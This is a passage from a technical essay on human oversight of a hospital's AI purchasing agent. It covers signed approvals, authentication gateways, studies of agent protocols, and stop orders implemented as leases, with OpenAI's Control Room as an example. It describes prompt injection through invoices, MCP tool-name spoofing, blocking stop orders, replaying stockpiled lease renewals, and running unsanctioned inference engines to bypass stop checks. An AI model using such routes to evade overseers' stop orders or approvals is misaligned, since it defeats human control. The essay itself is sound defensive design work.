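Small differences in how programs read a record can undermine these protections. If a record listed two account numbers under the same field name, the phone might display the first while the service pays the second. Schrock requires software to reject such records.

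The hospital's approval needs five elements. Without any one of them, a different attack becomes possible.

| Element | Example | Attack that returns without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature over the exact action | 4,800 euros to the syringe supplier's account | The agent uses the approval to pay someone else |
| Agent's identity | The purchasing agent | Another agent uses the approval |
| Fresh random value | 128 random bits chosen by the payment service | An attacker replays the approval and the hospital pays twice |
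| Sequence number | Decision 212 from this phone | An older decision replaces a newer one |
| Expiry time | 15 minutes after the request | An attacker holds the approval back and uses it weeks later |

**Agent's identity.** Suppose the hospital also has a maintenance agent that can request payments to the same supplier. If approvals didn't name the agent, the maintenance agent could use one meant for the purchasing agent, and the payment would be attributed to the wrong agent. The name also lets the service check that nobody approves their own request, as Schrock requires. But a name in a record doesn't prove which agent is making the request, so the payment service still has to authenticate the agent when the request arrives.

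**The random value** prevents replay only if the payment service remembers which values it has accepted. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) likewise notes that its prototype can check a proof without memory but needs memory to resist replay. If the hospital runs two copies of the payment service, they must share one list of used values, or each copy could accept the same approval once. A strict sequence number would also catch a replay, but it doesn't suit a service that has several payments waiting and must accept their approvals in any order.

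A **sequence number** adds little for a single payment. Under Schrock's scheme, a refusal uses up the random value, so the service rejects an approval of the same request if it arrives later. The number matters when separate decisions affect the same thing. Say the manager approves a standing order for 20 boxes of gloves a week, then approves a reduction to 5. The two approvals have different random values, and both are valid. If an attacker delays the first until after the second, the order goes back up to 20 boxes. A service that keeps the highest number seen for each standing order would reject the older decision.

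In Schrock's draft, each approval record includes a fingerprint of the latest receipt in the log rather than a sequence number. The fingerprint helps reveal tampering with the history. But none of the draft's six checks for verifying a receipt offline tests this link to the log, so the hospital would still need a rule for rejecting old decisions.

An expiry time limits how long an attacker can hold back an unused approval. Without one, the attacker could wait until the hospital has returned the syringes and cancelled the invoice, then submit the approval. The random value would not prevent this because the service has never seen it before. Schrock's example allows 15 minutes. A shorter period gives an attacker less time but rejects more genuine approvals from a manager with poor reception. Expiry also lets the service delete used random values once their approvals have expired, but it requires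 a clock that the attacker cannot change.

Stop orders need a slightly different format, with no expiry time, because a late stop order is still better than none. A sequence number is enough to keep an attacker from replaying an old one.

### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone used the manager's key, but neither the signature nor any further cryptography can show that she understood the payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes proof that a key holder signed, which is achievable, from proof that a person intended a specific effect, which remains an open problem.

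According to Schrock, the gravest risk in the protocol is that the phone displays one payment while the manager signs another. The first remedy is to draw the display from the signed record. For high-value payments, Schrock also requires a second display that the operator of the approval system does not control. The agent may add a short explanation, but the phone should show it as plain text and label it as unverified. At the hospital, citing a numbered rule, such as "over the allowance", is usually safer than free text, which could put confidential details into records kept for years.

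Some evidence suggests that the source of the display matters. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as automated approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when the approval card carried the agent's own description and 98% when trusted software generated it from the actual action. They also refused 16% of harmless requests designed to resemble attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. No people took part, so the figures do not predict how often the purchasing manager would spot a wrong account number.

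In the same tests, a second device had no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer. The manager's phone can still be necessary, because the confirmation on the computer is not independent once the agent controls that computer. The I-HITL theorems address this case.

Formal proofs cover part of these designs. Kodathala and colleagues used a proof tool to show that, under three stated assumptions, each approval applies to one action and works only once. Schrock's models rule out replay and self-approval, but they cover neither the link between the phone's signature and the approval record nor the directory of approvers' keys. Omitting the directory is serious because an operator who controls it alone could register his own key under the manager's name. Schrock proposes that the organisation sign the directory with a key the operator does not hold.

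### Checking who sent an instruction

The manager also sends the agent ordinary instructions, such as a request to buy blue gloves instead of white. The model receives her message as text, along with invoices, web pages and replies from other programs. If an invoice contains the same words as her message and both reach the model in the same form, the model has no basis for telling them apart. It can judge whether a message sounds like the manager, but an attacker can imitate her style.

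The harness can help by labelling the overseer's messages, but then the harness is doing the verification. The label is only as reliable as the harness's check, and the model may still follow an unlabelled instruction. Giving the model a secret password to look for is no better, because the model reads the password as text and might repeat it. If the model calls a program to check a signature, the harness also supplies the result as text.

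*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested how well models refuse attacks without outside verification. Its eight scenarios came from published incidents in which agents failed, for example by obeying people who had no authority to instruct them. The models that completed the full test refused between 38% and 100% of attacks. The most expensive model refused only half. A hospital that chose a model with a perfect score would still be relying on that model to judge the next attack equally well.

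Kodathala's alternative is a gateway on a separate machine, which corresponds to the hospital's enforcement point. The sender's device computes an authentication code from the message and a secret key that it shares with the gateway. The code covers the sender's identity, the session, a fingerprint of the message, a random value and the time. The gateway then makes three checks:

1. The message is recent, by default no more than five minutes old.
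2. The code matches, so the message is unaltered and comes from someone with the key.
3. The random value is new.

Each verified message gives the agent authority for a limited time. When the agent tries to act, it must cite the latest verified message, and the gateway checks what that sender is allowed to do. Text in an invoice may claim the manager's authority, but it lacks the code needed for verification. In Kodathala's tests, no attack succeeded against any of the 15 models when the gateway was in place. Kodathala, the only author, was testing their own system, and the results apply only to actions that pass through the gateway. In trials with two agent runtimes, the gateway gave no protection when the agent had another way to perform the same action.

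The gateway also leaves prompt injection partly unsolved. If the manager asks the agent to process today's invoices, an instruction planted in one of them runs under her verified authority, and only the limits on that authority constrain it. In simulated banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven payments and other actions that attackers tried to cause, but also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

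This kind of authentication code suits ordinary instructions but not approvals that an auditor may examine, because the sender and the gateway hold the same key and either could have produced the code. Schrock therefore bans shared keys from the evidence that outsiders check and relies on signatures instead.

The harness and the payment service should verify and carry out stop orders and permission changes without needing the model's agreement. The harness can tell the model afterwards. The model has no way to confirm a message such as "your limit is now 500 euros", but it doesn't need to, because the payment service enforces the limit.

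### What studies of agent protocols found

A hospital may want to send these messages over an existing protocol. Two widely used ones are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024 to connect agents with tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 to let agents delegate tasks to one another.

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) searches the A2A specification for flaws that would remain even if every program followed it perfectly and used all its optional safeguards. The attacker is a legitimate, logged-in participant who only sends permitted messages. With the help of language models, the researchers turned the specification into 929 formal statements and then into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions. They then searched this map for sequences of permitted messages that violated one of the protocol's security goals.

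Five runs produced 17 candidate flaws. An automated check rejected one, and three of the paper's authors reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, rejected four and found one duplicate, so 11 of the 15 distinct candidates (73%) were correct. A language model given the specification without the map proposed nine flaws, none of which passed the same check. Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines accuracy with completeness. That score implies that the method missed nothing, but the reviewers only judged flaws it had proposed, so the number it missed is unknown.

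Two of the 11 findings apply directly to overseers. In A2A, each agent knows only the identity of the agent that contacted it. If the hospital's agent delegates a price comparison to a second agent, which delegates it to a third, the third agent's request for authorisation reaches the manager as though the hospital's own agent had sent it. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record of the original requester and every agent in between. A2A also sets no time limit on a task waiting for a person's answer, so a request can remain open indefinitely. An expiry time in the approval would at least make a late answer harmless.

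*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP and A2A with Agora, which lets agents negotiate their own message formats, and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which gives each agent a cryptographic identity. Anbiaee and colleagues rated 12 risks in each protocol, four each for set-up, operation and updates. They scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two, counting 6 or 9 as high risk. During operation, they rated MCP and Agora as high risk overall and A2A as moderate. ANP generally did better because of its identity system, but no protocol had a low rating for every risk at set-up. The ratings are expert judgements based on the specifications, not on incidents, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a ranking.

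Old credentials may keep working after a system changes. In the same way, a purchasing manager's credentials may still work after the manager leaves the hospital. Schrock notes that an offline check can show that a key was valid when someone signed, but not that it is still valid. The payment service therefore needs a current list of approvers.

Anbiaee and colleagues also tested MCP, which has no required way to tie a tool's name to the organisation that provides it. They connected an agent program to two servers offering a payment tool with the same name, one genuine and one run by an attacker. When the program chose the first tool listed, it picked the wrong one in 0 of 100 trials with the genuine server first and in 100 of 100 with the attacker first. When the descriptions were identical and it chose at random, it picked the wrong one 52 times. These results follow almost directly from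 the selection rules, so they show that the mistake is possible under MCP but not how often it happens in practice. The hospital should identify the payment service by its key, since anyone can copy its name.

Neither study examined stop orders or human approval in detail, and most of the flaws concern how agents find and use one another. The approval format described above would withstand many of these flaws because the payment service checks the manager's signature on the exact payment, regardless of which agents or protocols delivered the approval. But any agent along the way can still fail to pass the approval on.

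## How designers decide what to leave out

A signature cannot force an agent to pass on an approval, so the hospital can either look for another way to guarantee delivery or state that its threat model excludes blocked messages. Every designer excludes something because, as Rescorla and Korver observe, an attacker with enough dedication and resources can defeat nearly any security system. It is hard to tell a justified exclusion from a gap the designer never noticed.

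### What the IETF's guidelines assume

The IETF publishes its standards and other technical documents as Requests for Comments, or RFCs, and every RFC must include a section on security considerations. Rescorla and Korver wrote their guidelines because these sections had historically been weak. They assume that an attacker has almost complete control of the network and can read, change, forge or remove any packet without either end noticing. They generally assume that the computers at both ends have not been compromised.

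Removing a message is therefore one of the attacker's ordinary powers, and a designer who leaves it out of the threat model should say so. Rescorla and Korver want threat models to state explicitly which threats are excluded. The hospital's finance director, for example, may assume that stop orders arrive if the designers mention only that the orders are signed. If the designers state that an order may not arrive, the director can ask how much the agent could spend in the meantime.

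Rescorla and Korver consider it extraordinarily difficult to protect a protocol once an attacker has compromised one of the two computers, but they add that designers can still limit the damage. Designers can likewise limit the damage from many attacks they cannot prevent. The payment service's spending limit, for example, restricts what a dishonest agent can take without approval, even though it does nothing to keep the agent honest.

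They also suggest sorting attacks by the capabilities they require, which helps with a term as broad as "denial of service". An attacker can flood the payment service just by sending it packets, without seeing the replies. To remove one particular stop order, the attacker has to control a machine on its route. The hospital may have good reasons to exclude only one of these attacks, so its threat model should specify which one.

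Two later RFCs have updated Rescorla and Korver's guidelines. Yoav Nir and Magnus Westerlund drafted a replacement in 2016, but it expired without becoming an RFC. The IETF mailing-list notice *I-D Action* (2020) announced another draft, which described the guidelines as a candidate for update because threats had changed so much since 2003.

### Reasons for an exclusion

Designers usually justify leaving an attack out of a threat model with one of five arguments, each of which needs its own kind of evidence: the protocol cannot prevent the attack, another part of the system already prevents it, preventing it would take too many resources, it does little harm, or leaving it out makes a proof manageable.

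Messaging Layer Security, an IETF protocol for encrypted group chat, cannot prevent the service that delivers a group's messages from dropping them. RFC 9750 (2025), the protocol's architecture document, acknowledges this. Encryption keeps the service from reading the messages, but more encryption would not ensure their delivery, just as it would not help if someone blocked an overseer's order to stop an agent. To leave out an attack because it cannot be prevented, a designer has to show that no protocol at that layer could prevent it, not merely that her own does not. Even then, she is excused only from preventing the attack, since numbered messages would still let the members detect a loss.

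Designers sometimes leave out an attack because another part of the system deals with it. Breckenridge and colleagues ignore replay in their definitions, but they explain that a service can put a random value in each request if it needs a fresh approval every time. The hospital's approval format already includes one. Its staff can test this defence by sending the same approval twice and checking that the payment service rejects the second copy. The evidence has to come from the finished system, because two teams can easily each leave an attack to the other, and a statement that another layer is responsible does not show that anybody built the defence.

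An argument for leaving out a defence because of its cost needs figures. If a second mobile connection for the payment service costs 600 euros a year, and a stop order that arrives a day late can cost 144,000 euros, the connection breaks even if it prevents one such delay in 240 years. Private lines to the overseers' homes, at 50,000 euros a year, would have to prevent one about every three years. These estimates need some caution. An attacker who can block messages will wait until blocking them benefits him, so past outages are a poor guide to how often he will strike.

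A designer who argues that an attack does little harm should consider the worst message the attacker could choose, not a typical one. An attacker who blocks a hospital's approval for a delivery of printer paper delays the supplier, but the offices can manage. If the blocked approval is for the last filters that fit a ward's ventilators, the ward may run out, even though the payment service still holds the money safely. The hospital would need to know which purchases are urgent and how long its stock would last.

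Finally, researchers leave things out to keep a proof manageable. Breckenridge and colleagues model one human and one trusted device. They acknowledge that a real service with many users must identify which person approved an action, but for simplicity they assume that somebody has already tied each device to its owner. This assumption is reasonable in mathematics, but the proof doesn't rule out a clerk registering his own phone as the manager's, so the hospital has to control registration itself. Anyone who relies on a proof should find out what makes each of its assumptions true in the system as built.

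### What four oversight protocols leave out

Published designs for human oversight vary widely in how clearly they state what they exclude. CHEQ and HEM are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals rather than standards, and anyone can submit one to the IETF. A draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it, and the IETF asks people to cite it only as "work in progress". Sato marks HEM as intended for the standards track, but it has no formal status in the IETF's records. Version 04, from June 2026, expires on 10 December. I-HITL comes from a research paper.

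*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a fourth design, from the company Brightbeam AI, in which people and agents assign, review and approve work in a shared workspace. A server called the coordinator checks each message and adds it to a permanent log. CHAP is also a working draft, though it comes with two working implementations.

None of the four guarantees that a message will arrive. The last version of CHEQ, from October 2025, has no security considerations section, and its sections for the protocol's details contain only a note that they will be filled in. One of the twelve requirements Rosenberg and colleagues list is protection against an agent that replays an old confirmation, but none concerns delivery, even though the agent can drop the confirmation links. If it did, the airline would hold the booking, and the draft sets no limit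 on how long the request stays open. Every RFC needs a security section, so Rosenberg and colleagues would have had to write one before publication. Its absence therefore suggests an unfinished proposal more than a decision to exclude anything.

Sato leaves delivery to whoever deploys HEM and suggests that a protocol like CHEQ could handle it. The two designs would need changes to work together. Sato forbids the agent to access the request sent to the overseers, because it contains their contact details, but under CHEQ the agent would carry the overseers' link to the decision. The hospital could combine the designs if the payment service sent the link straight to the manager's phone.

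Shahid and colleagues are more systematic, describing seven threats, from replay to a compromised coordinator, and giving a countermeasure for each. Where the protocol, CHAP, cannot handle a threat alone, they give the operator a task. For example, a network failure may leave two coordinators building separate logs, which CHAP can detect but the operator has to repair. They exclude inference from metadata without giving a reason. They also exclude denial of service at the transport layer, the software that moves data between machines, and leave it to that layer's own controls. Those controls can reduce a flood, but they cannot force a hostile machine on the route to forward a message, so relying on them addresses only part of what Shahid and colleagues exclude.

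Breckenridge and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could cause serious trouble by blocking selected approvals or by reordering approvals that are individually harmless, but they leave it to the application to prevent this. Suppose the manager approves an order from a new syringe supplier and, separately, approves cancelling the same order with the old one. An attacker who blocks only the cancellation leaves the hospital paying both suppliers. The approval that got through is genuine, so their security property still holds. To avoid this, the payment service would have to present the two decisions as a single request.

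### Silence, floods and unnoticed gaps

Sato gives more attention to what happens while a request waits for an answer. Once HEM's enforcement component asks a person a question, it refuses every change to the affected order, and the agent may only read and plan. This stops the agent from acting before the answer arrives, but Sato recognises that it also allows denial of service, because anyone who can trigger a request can freeze the order. If the hospital lists three overseers, gives each 15 minutes and gets no answer, the order stays frozen for up to 46 minutes, including the 30 seconds allowed for notifying each successor. By default, the component then suspends the order until somebody resolves the matter by hand.

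Sato's remedy is to limit how often an agent may ask questions, but this creates a smaller problem. A planted instruction might lead the purchasing agent to ask about printer paper until it reaches the limit. The agent may then be unable to ask about the invoice with the unfamiliar bank account.

Attackers can sometimes deny service by forging messages rather than blocking them. HEM ends an agent's session if it receives notice that the agent's overall task has been cancelled, so a forged cancellation would halt legitimate work. Cryptography can prevent this, and Sato requires cancellation signals to be authenticated. A designer who excluded all denial of service from the threat model would needlessly give up this protection.

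The harm from a blocked request depends on what the system does when nobody answers. HEM's operators must decide in advance whether the component will ask the next overseer, suspend the order, end the session or approve the action automatically when one overseer's time runs out. The time limit starts even if the component has recorded only an attempt to deliver the request, so where automatic approval applies, an attacker who blocks the request can get the action approved without forging anything. Sato forbids automatic approval for high-value actions and for actions that a written policy sends to a person. That would cover the hospital's payments above the allowance. The remaining cases must still pass a policy check, which Sato accepts reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

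In CHAP, if a person doesn't answer a short question by the deadline, such as whether to refund a customer or replace the goods, a default applies. An attacker who can delay answers can therefore choose whether the person's answer or the default takes effect, so the default should be the option that does less damage if it is wrong.

Breckenridge et al. and Shahid et al. both exclude from their threat models people who approve requests without reading them. Sato argues that such approval is not effective oversight and advises operators to monitor the reasons people record for their decisions, but leaves firm duties to a later document. No message format can make a person think, so this exclusion is fair on its own. It is much less fair when the designer also excludes flooding, because an approver flooded with requests may stop reading them. Excluding both leaves an attacker a way to get harmful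 payments approved, which the protocol is supposed to prevent.

Other gaps are not on any list of exclusions. The signature on a HEM decision covers the request's identifier, the person, the type of decision and the time. If a manager approves a payment on condition that it stays under 2,000 euros, the signature shows that she set a condition but does not cover the figure. Unless something else protects the message, an attacker could raise the figure without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole decision would fix this.

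CHAP may have a similar gap. Its coordinator rejects replays partly by requiring each message to cite the latest log entry. Every accepted message adds an entry, so an agent that posts updates quickly could make the manager's order to pause out of date before it arrives. Shahid and colleagues exclude denial of service only at the transport layer, so this attack is within their scope, but they do not include it among their seven threats. An implementation could exempt pause orders from the citation requirement and rely on their unique identifiers to catch replays.

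Stop orders get little attention. CHEQ and I-HITL deal only with approvals. HEM lets an overseer end the agent's session, but each decision must answer an open request, so the manager could not use one to halt an agent that has asked nothing. CHAP, however, has commands to pause and cancel work. Wu (2026) notes in another Internet-Draft, *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, that no standard protocol yet exists for interventions such as immediately suspending an agent's task. A hospital that adopts a published protocol for its approvals will probably still have to design its own stop orders.

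| Protocol | Blocked messages | No answer arrives | Approval without reading | Orders to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHEQ | Not addressed | Not specified | Not addressed | None |
| HEM | Left to the deployment, with failed deliveries logged | Ask the next person, suspend, end the session or, in limited cases, approve | Advice to operators | End the session, in answer to an open request |
| I-HITL | Attacker may block any message; harm from selective blocking is out of scope | Service has no proof, so it does not act | Out of scope | None |
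| CHAP | Left to the transport | Short questions get a default answer | Out of scope | Pause and cancel |

### Four questions for any exclusion

Designers exclude many attacks because they guess that those attacks are unlikely. A stricter test is to assume that the attack succeeds completely, whenever the attacker chooses, and then ask four questions.

1. *Who gains?* The gain may be indirect. A rival supplier earns nothing from a blocked approval unless the hospital turns to him when its usual order fails to arrive.
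2. *What harm follows?* The designer should trace the consequences beyond the channel, to the wards and the bank account, and should include other excluded attacks that could happen at the same time.
3. *Who notices?* A person notices a missing message only if she expects one, and she notices it soon only if she expects it at a particular time.
4. *What limits the harm?* A safeguard counts only if it works without the message that the attacker has blocked.

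The answers can differ sharply between two messages on the same channel, as the hospital's approvals and daily payment lists show.

| Question | Blocked approval for 4,800 euros | Blocked daily list of payments |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | Perhaps a rival supplier | Anyone stealing within the agent's allowance |
| What harm follows? | The supplier waits, and a ward may run short | The theft continues unseen |
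| Who notices? | The supplier, who asks for the money | The manager, if she expects the list at a set time |
| What limits the harm? | The payment service keeps the money | The allowance, at 144,000 euros a day |

The hospital can reasonably exclude blocked approvals from its threat model if it keeps enough stock of essential supplies. It has less reason to exclude a blocked list, because an attacker could take 432,000 euros if the manager took three days to notice that the list was missing. An alarm on her phone that sounds whenever the list is late would help, because the attacker cannot silence it by blocking messages. If the payment service sent the list every hour instead of every day, the alarm would sound after a loss of about 6,000 euros. The manager would then send a stop order, but an attacker who had blocked the list might be able to block the order too.

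## When denial of service can safely be left out

A blocked stop order is dangerous because the payment service keeps processing the agent's payments until the order arrives. Blocking an approval does less harm, since the service refuses the payment without it. A system *fails closed* if the agent loses its authority to act when the channel fails, and *fails open* if the agent keeps that authority. The hospital's arrangement fails closed for payments above the allowance and open for those below it.

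A designer can safely exclude denial of service if stopping the agent does little harm and the agent loses its authority when communication with its overseers stops. That loss of authority must be enforced at a point the attacker cannot reach. Blocking the channel then causes work and delay for the overseers, but it never lets the agent do something they have not allowed.

### A lost approval means no payment

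The payment service does not release the 4,800 euros for the syringes if a network attacker blocks the request, blocks the manager's answer or delays the answer until it expires. If the manager refused the payment, blocking her refusal changes nothing, because the service would not have paid anyway.

Blocking a message cannot make an agent more dangerous if the agent does the same thing when no message arrives as it would under the most cautious instruction the message could have carried. Approvals meet this condition because an agent waiting for approval does not act without it, just as it would not act after a refusal. Stop orders do not, because an agent that never receives one keeps working.

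Computer scientists make a related distinction between safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. "The service never pays a large sum without approval" is a safety property, and "the service pays once the manager has approved" is a liveness property. An attacker who can drop every message can always defeat the liveness property, but cannot defeat the safety property by dropping messages alone. The service cannot tell a blocked approval from a delayed one, so if it never pays while waiting, it will not pay if the approval never arrives.

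Each condition can fail in practice. Silence no longer removes authority if the system automatically approves unanswered requests, as Sato's HEM allows for some actions. The enforcement point is little use if the agent can pay another way, such as with a company card saved on a supplier's website.

Stopping can also do more harm than it seems, depending on what people do instead. When the agent can't pay, purchasing staff will pay urgent invoices by hand. A fraudster who knows this could block the channel and then phone the office, posing as a supplier with new bank details. The hospital should therefore apply the same approvals and list of account numbers to manual payments.

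The argument covers only lost and delayed approvals. The hospital has to keep floods of requests in its threat model, because a flood does not depend on approvals being lost or delayed. A cap on the number of requests waiting for the manager would help, and it would also fail closed, because the service would hold any requests above the cap.

### The safe state on a railway

Railway engineers use the same reasoning. The European standard EN 50159 covers safety-related messages that cross networks not designed for safety. Its 2010 edition, as amended in 2020, considers only those deliberate attacks that use messages to safety-related applications. It does not cover keeping the messages secret or "preventing overloading of the transmission system" (EVS, 2020).

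That edition is now out of date. *EN 50159:2026* (2026) drops this exclusion from its scope, and EVS (2026) lists the new edition as valid from 1 September 2026. For networks with more than a negligible risk of unauthorised access, the new edition defines an interface to separate cybersecurity standards. A designer who cites EN 50159 as a precedent for ignoring overload should therefore name the older edition. A designer who follows the new edition has to check that those cybersecurity standards, and the finished system, deal with overload.

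The older exclusion made sense because a railway usually has a safe state to return to. SIST (2002), the Slovenian publication of a 2001 predecessor, requires equipment to detect communication errors and start a safety reaction. The January 2025 draft of *EN 50159:2026* defines a safety reaction as a protective response to an event such as a failure of the transmission system. The reaction may put the equipment into a "safe fall back state", in which it does less but remains safe. A train that no longer receives the messages permitting it to proceed usually brakes to a stop, whether the cause is a broken cable or an attacker.

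The network then affects punctuality but not safety. An earlier standard for open networks, published in Britain by the standards body BSI, uses the network's properties only to define performance and, for safety, allows the network to have any properties. The 2001 standard likewise accepts a single physical transmission path as sufficient for safety. In the same way, the hospital's mobile network can delay a large payment but cannot affect whether it is authorised.

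The 2025 draft leaves out the prevention of overload but still addresses its effects. It counts deleted and delayed messages among the errors that can lead to danger, along with corrupted, repeated, inserted and reordered ones. Railway equipment has to notice that a message is late even if nothing in the standard makes it arrive on time. The draft also leaves reliability out of its requirements, but recommends keeping it in mind as a major aspect of operational safety. One reason may be that when trains keep stopping, staff have to move them under manual procedures, with fewer automatic protections. The hospital faces a similar problem when its staff pay invoices by hand.

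### Why more confirmations do not help

Payments within the allowance still fail open. The manager's phone can repeat each stop order until it receives a confirmation from the payment service. This works well on a network that is merely unreliable, but an attacker can block every copy, and without a confirmation the manager can't tell whether her order arrived.

The *two generals problem* shows why further messages cannot remove all such doubt. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy-held valley. Either army will lose if it attacks alone, so they must agree on a time, but the enemy may capture any messenger who crosses the valley. The first general proposes dawn, but he won't attack unless he knows the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation, but then he needs to know the confirmation arrived.

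No exchange of messages can settle the matter:

1. Suppose some scheme guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, and that they do attack if every messenger gets through. Choose the scheme that needs the fewest messages. It must use at least one, because the second general does not know the time until he receives it.
2. Consider the last message. Its sender receives nothing afterwards, so he acts in the same way whether or not it arrives. He attacks.
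3. The other general must therefore attack even if that message goes missing. Otherwise one army would attack alone.
4. The last message makes no difference, so the generals could leave it out. But that gives a scheme with fewer messages, which contradicts step 1.

The manager's problem is easier than the generals' because one of her two possible mistakes is worse than the other. If she thinks the agent has stopped when it is still running, it can keep spending the hospital's money. The opposite mistake only delays some invoices. She needs a design that rules out the first mistake and tolerates the second, which does not require perfect agreement with the payment service.

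### Turning a stop order into a lease

A *lease* is authority that expires at a set time unless someone renews it. Now, the agent keeps its allowance until a stop order arrives. Under a lease, the allowance might last 35 seconds, and the manager's phone would send the payment service a signed renewal every 10 seconds. She would stop the agent by telling the phone to stop sending renewals.

The phone should also send an ordinary stop order, which will usually arrive almost at once, but the manager's control no longer depends on it. An attacker who blocks the stop order does not extend the lease, and one who blocks the renewals causes the agent to stop. Once enough time has passed, the manager knows that the lease has ended, even without confirmation.

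The most the agent can spend after she decides to stop it is

*r*(*L*(1 + *e*) + *a*)

where *r* is the rate at which it can spend, *L* is the length of the lease, *e* is the relative error of the clock that times the lease, and *a* is the time that actions already under way take to finish. The worst case is a final renewal that leaves the phone just before she presses the button.

At 100 euros a minute, the hospital could lose about 58 euros during a 35-second lease, leaving out *e* and *a*. If the clock ran 1% slow and unfinished payments took another 10 seconds, the loss would be about 76 euros. Without a lease, an attacker who blocked the stop order for a day could cost the hospital 144,000 euros.

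Unless an attacker can tamper with the clock, its error rarely matters, because an ordinary quartz clock drifts by only a few thousandths of a second in that time. Unfinished actions need more care, because a weekly standing order that the agent has already set up could keep paying for months after the lease ends. The service should check the lease immediately before sending each payment, including payments the agent scheduled earlier.

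The formula also treats spending as a steady flow, but payments come in lumps. If the service resets its spending count at the start of each clock minute, the agent can spend 100 euros in the last second of one minute and another 100 in the first second of the next. A 35-second lease could then expose 200 euros. Counting over the preceding 60 seconds instead would limit the loss to 100.

### When the lease begins

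The attacker must not be able to choose when a lease starts. Suppose the payment service begins a new 35-second lease whenever a renewal arrives. An attacker on the network could collect the phone's renewals and deliver the oldest one every 30 seconds. The agent would keep working, so nobody would notice. The phone sends 360 renewals an hour, so the attacker would deliver 120 and keep 240.

When the manager tries to stop the agent, the attacker delivers the stored renewals one at a time, and each keeps the agent running for another 35 seconds. Together they last 2 hours and 20 minutes, long enough for the agent to spend 14,000 euros. Signature checks do not detect the attack because every renewal is genuine. Random values and sequence numbers do not help either, because the service has not received these renewals before and they arrive in their original order.

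One solution is to give each renewal an absolute expiry, such as 14:05:35, so that the stored renewals soon become useless. But the phone's clock and the service's clock must then agree. If the service's clock is five minutes behind, every lease lasts five minutes too long. The hospital has to add the largest likely difference between the clocks to *L* and make sure an attacker cannot set either one.

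The other solution is for the service to send the phone a challenge, which is a new random value, and note the time on its own clock. The phone signs the value and returns it, and the lease runs for 35 seconds from the moment the service *sent* the challenge. The attacker cannot stockpile answers to challenges that do not exist yet, and delaying an answer only uses up part of the lease. This method needs just one reliable clock, which must measure 35 seconds correctly but need not show the right time of day. The drawback is that each renewal requires two messages to arrive.

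### Choosing the length

A shorter lease limits the loss, but it also stops the agent by accident more often. With renewals every 10 seconds and a 35-second lease, three more renewals can arrive before the lease expires if the last one takes less than five seconds. The agent stops only if all three fail to arrive in time.

If the network loses 1% of messages and each loss is independent, the chance of losing three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. The phone sends 8,640 renewals a day, so the hospital can expect about 0.0086 false stops a day, or about one every 116 days. A 25-second lease leaves time for only two renewals and causes about 0.86 false stops a day. The table extends the calculation to other lease lengths, again leaving out *e* and *a*.

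| Length of lease | Renewals that can arrive in time | False stops at 1% independent loss | Most the agent can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1 | 86 a day | 25 euros |
| 25 seconds | 2 | 0.86 a day | 42 euros |
| 35 seconds | 3 | One in about 116 days | 58 euros |
| 45 seconds | 4 | One in about 32 years | 75 euros |

Fresh challenges make false stops more frequent. If the network loses 1% of messages in each direction, about 2% of renewals fail, and a 35-second lease stops the agent by accident about once every 15 days.

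All these figures are probably too optimistic, because real losses cluster. If the manager steps into a lift and her phone has no signal for two minutes, 12 renewals in a row are lost, which would almost never happen if losses were independent.

The hospital should therefore measure how long its outages last and use those measurements instead. With one-way renewals every 10 seconds and a 35-second lease, an outage shorter than 20 seconds does not stop the agent. An outage of 20 to 30 seconds may stop it, depending on when it begins, and a longer one always does. Suppose a month's records show 60 outages of more than 30 seconds, of which three lasted more than five minutes. The 35-second lease would have stopped the agent about 60 times. A lease of slightly over five minutes would have stopped it about three times but raised the possible loss to about 500 euros. The hospital might well prefer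 the longer lease.

An attacker can cause more stops than the outage records suggest, though he cannot increase the amount at risk. But if the agent stops several times a day, staff may be tempted to extend the lease to a whole day or switch the lease off, and an attacker might cause stops to get them to do so. The payment service should treat any change to the length of the lease as a permission change and require a signed order for it.

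The manager's phone is also a poor source of renewals at night, when its battery may run out. The hospital could instead use a small server outside the agent's reach, connected to the payment service by a fixed line. But an attacker could then block the manager's instruction to stop from reaching the server, so the server needs its own lease, which the phone renews. If that lease lasts five minutes, the two delays add up to 335 seconds and the possible loss rises to about 558 euros.

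Automatic renewals show only that a device is working. If the hospital wants evidence that a person is on duty, it can require the manager to confirm her presence at the start of each shift, and it can cut the allowance to zero if nobody does.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI announced a much larger system of this kind in *Control Room* on 9 November 2026. The central system tracks every research workload in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room goes down, model output stops.

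Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, sets out the steps:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests an identifier from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends its identifier to Control Room, which records the job as terminated. The engines then refuse its requests.

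According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, OpenAI put the check for stop orders in the inference engine because many researchers write the code for individual jobs and often change it, whereas all its research relies on very few inference code paths. A job with faulty code therefore cannot ignore an order to stop. OpenAI also searches continuously for engines that someone has started without it, since a job could use one to get around the check.

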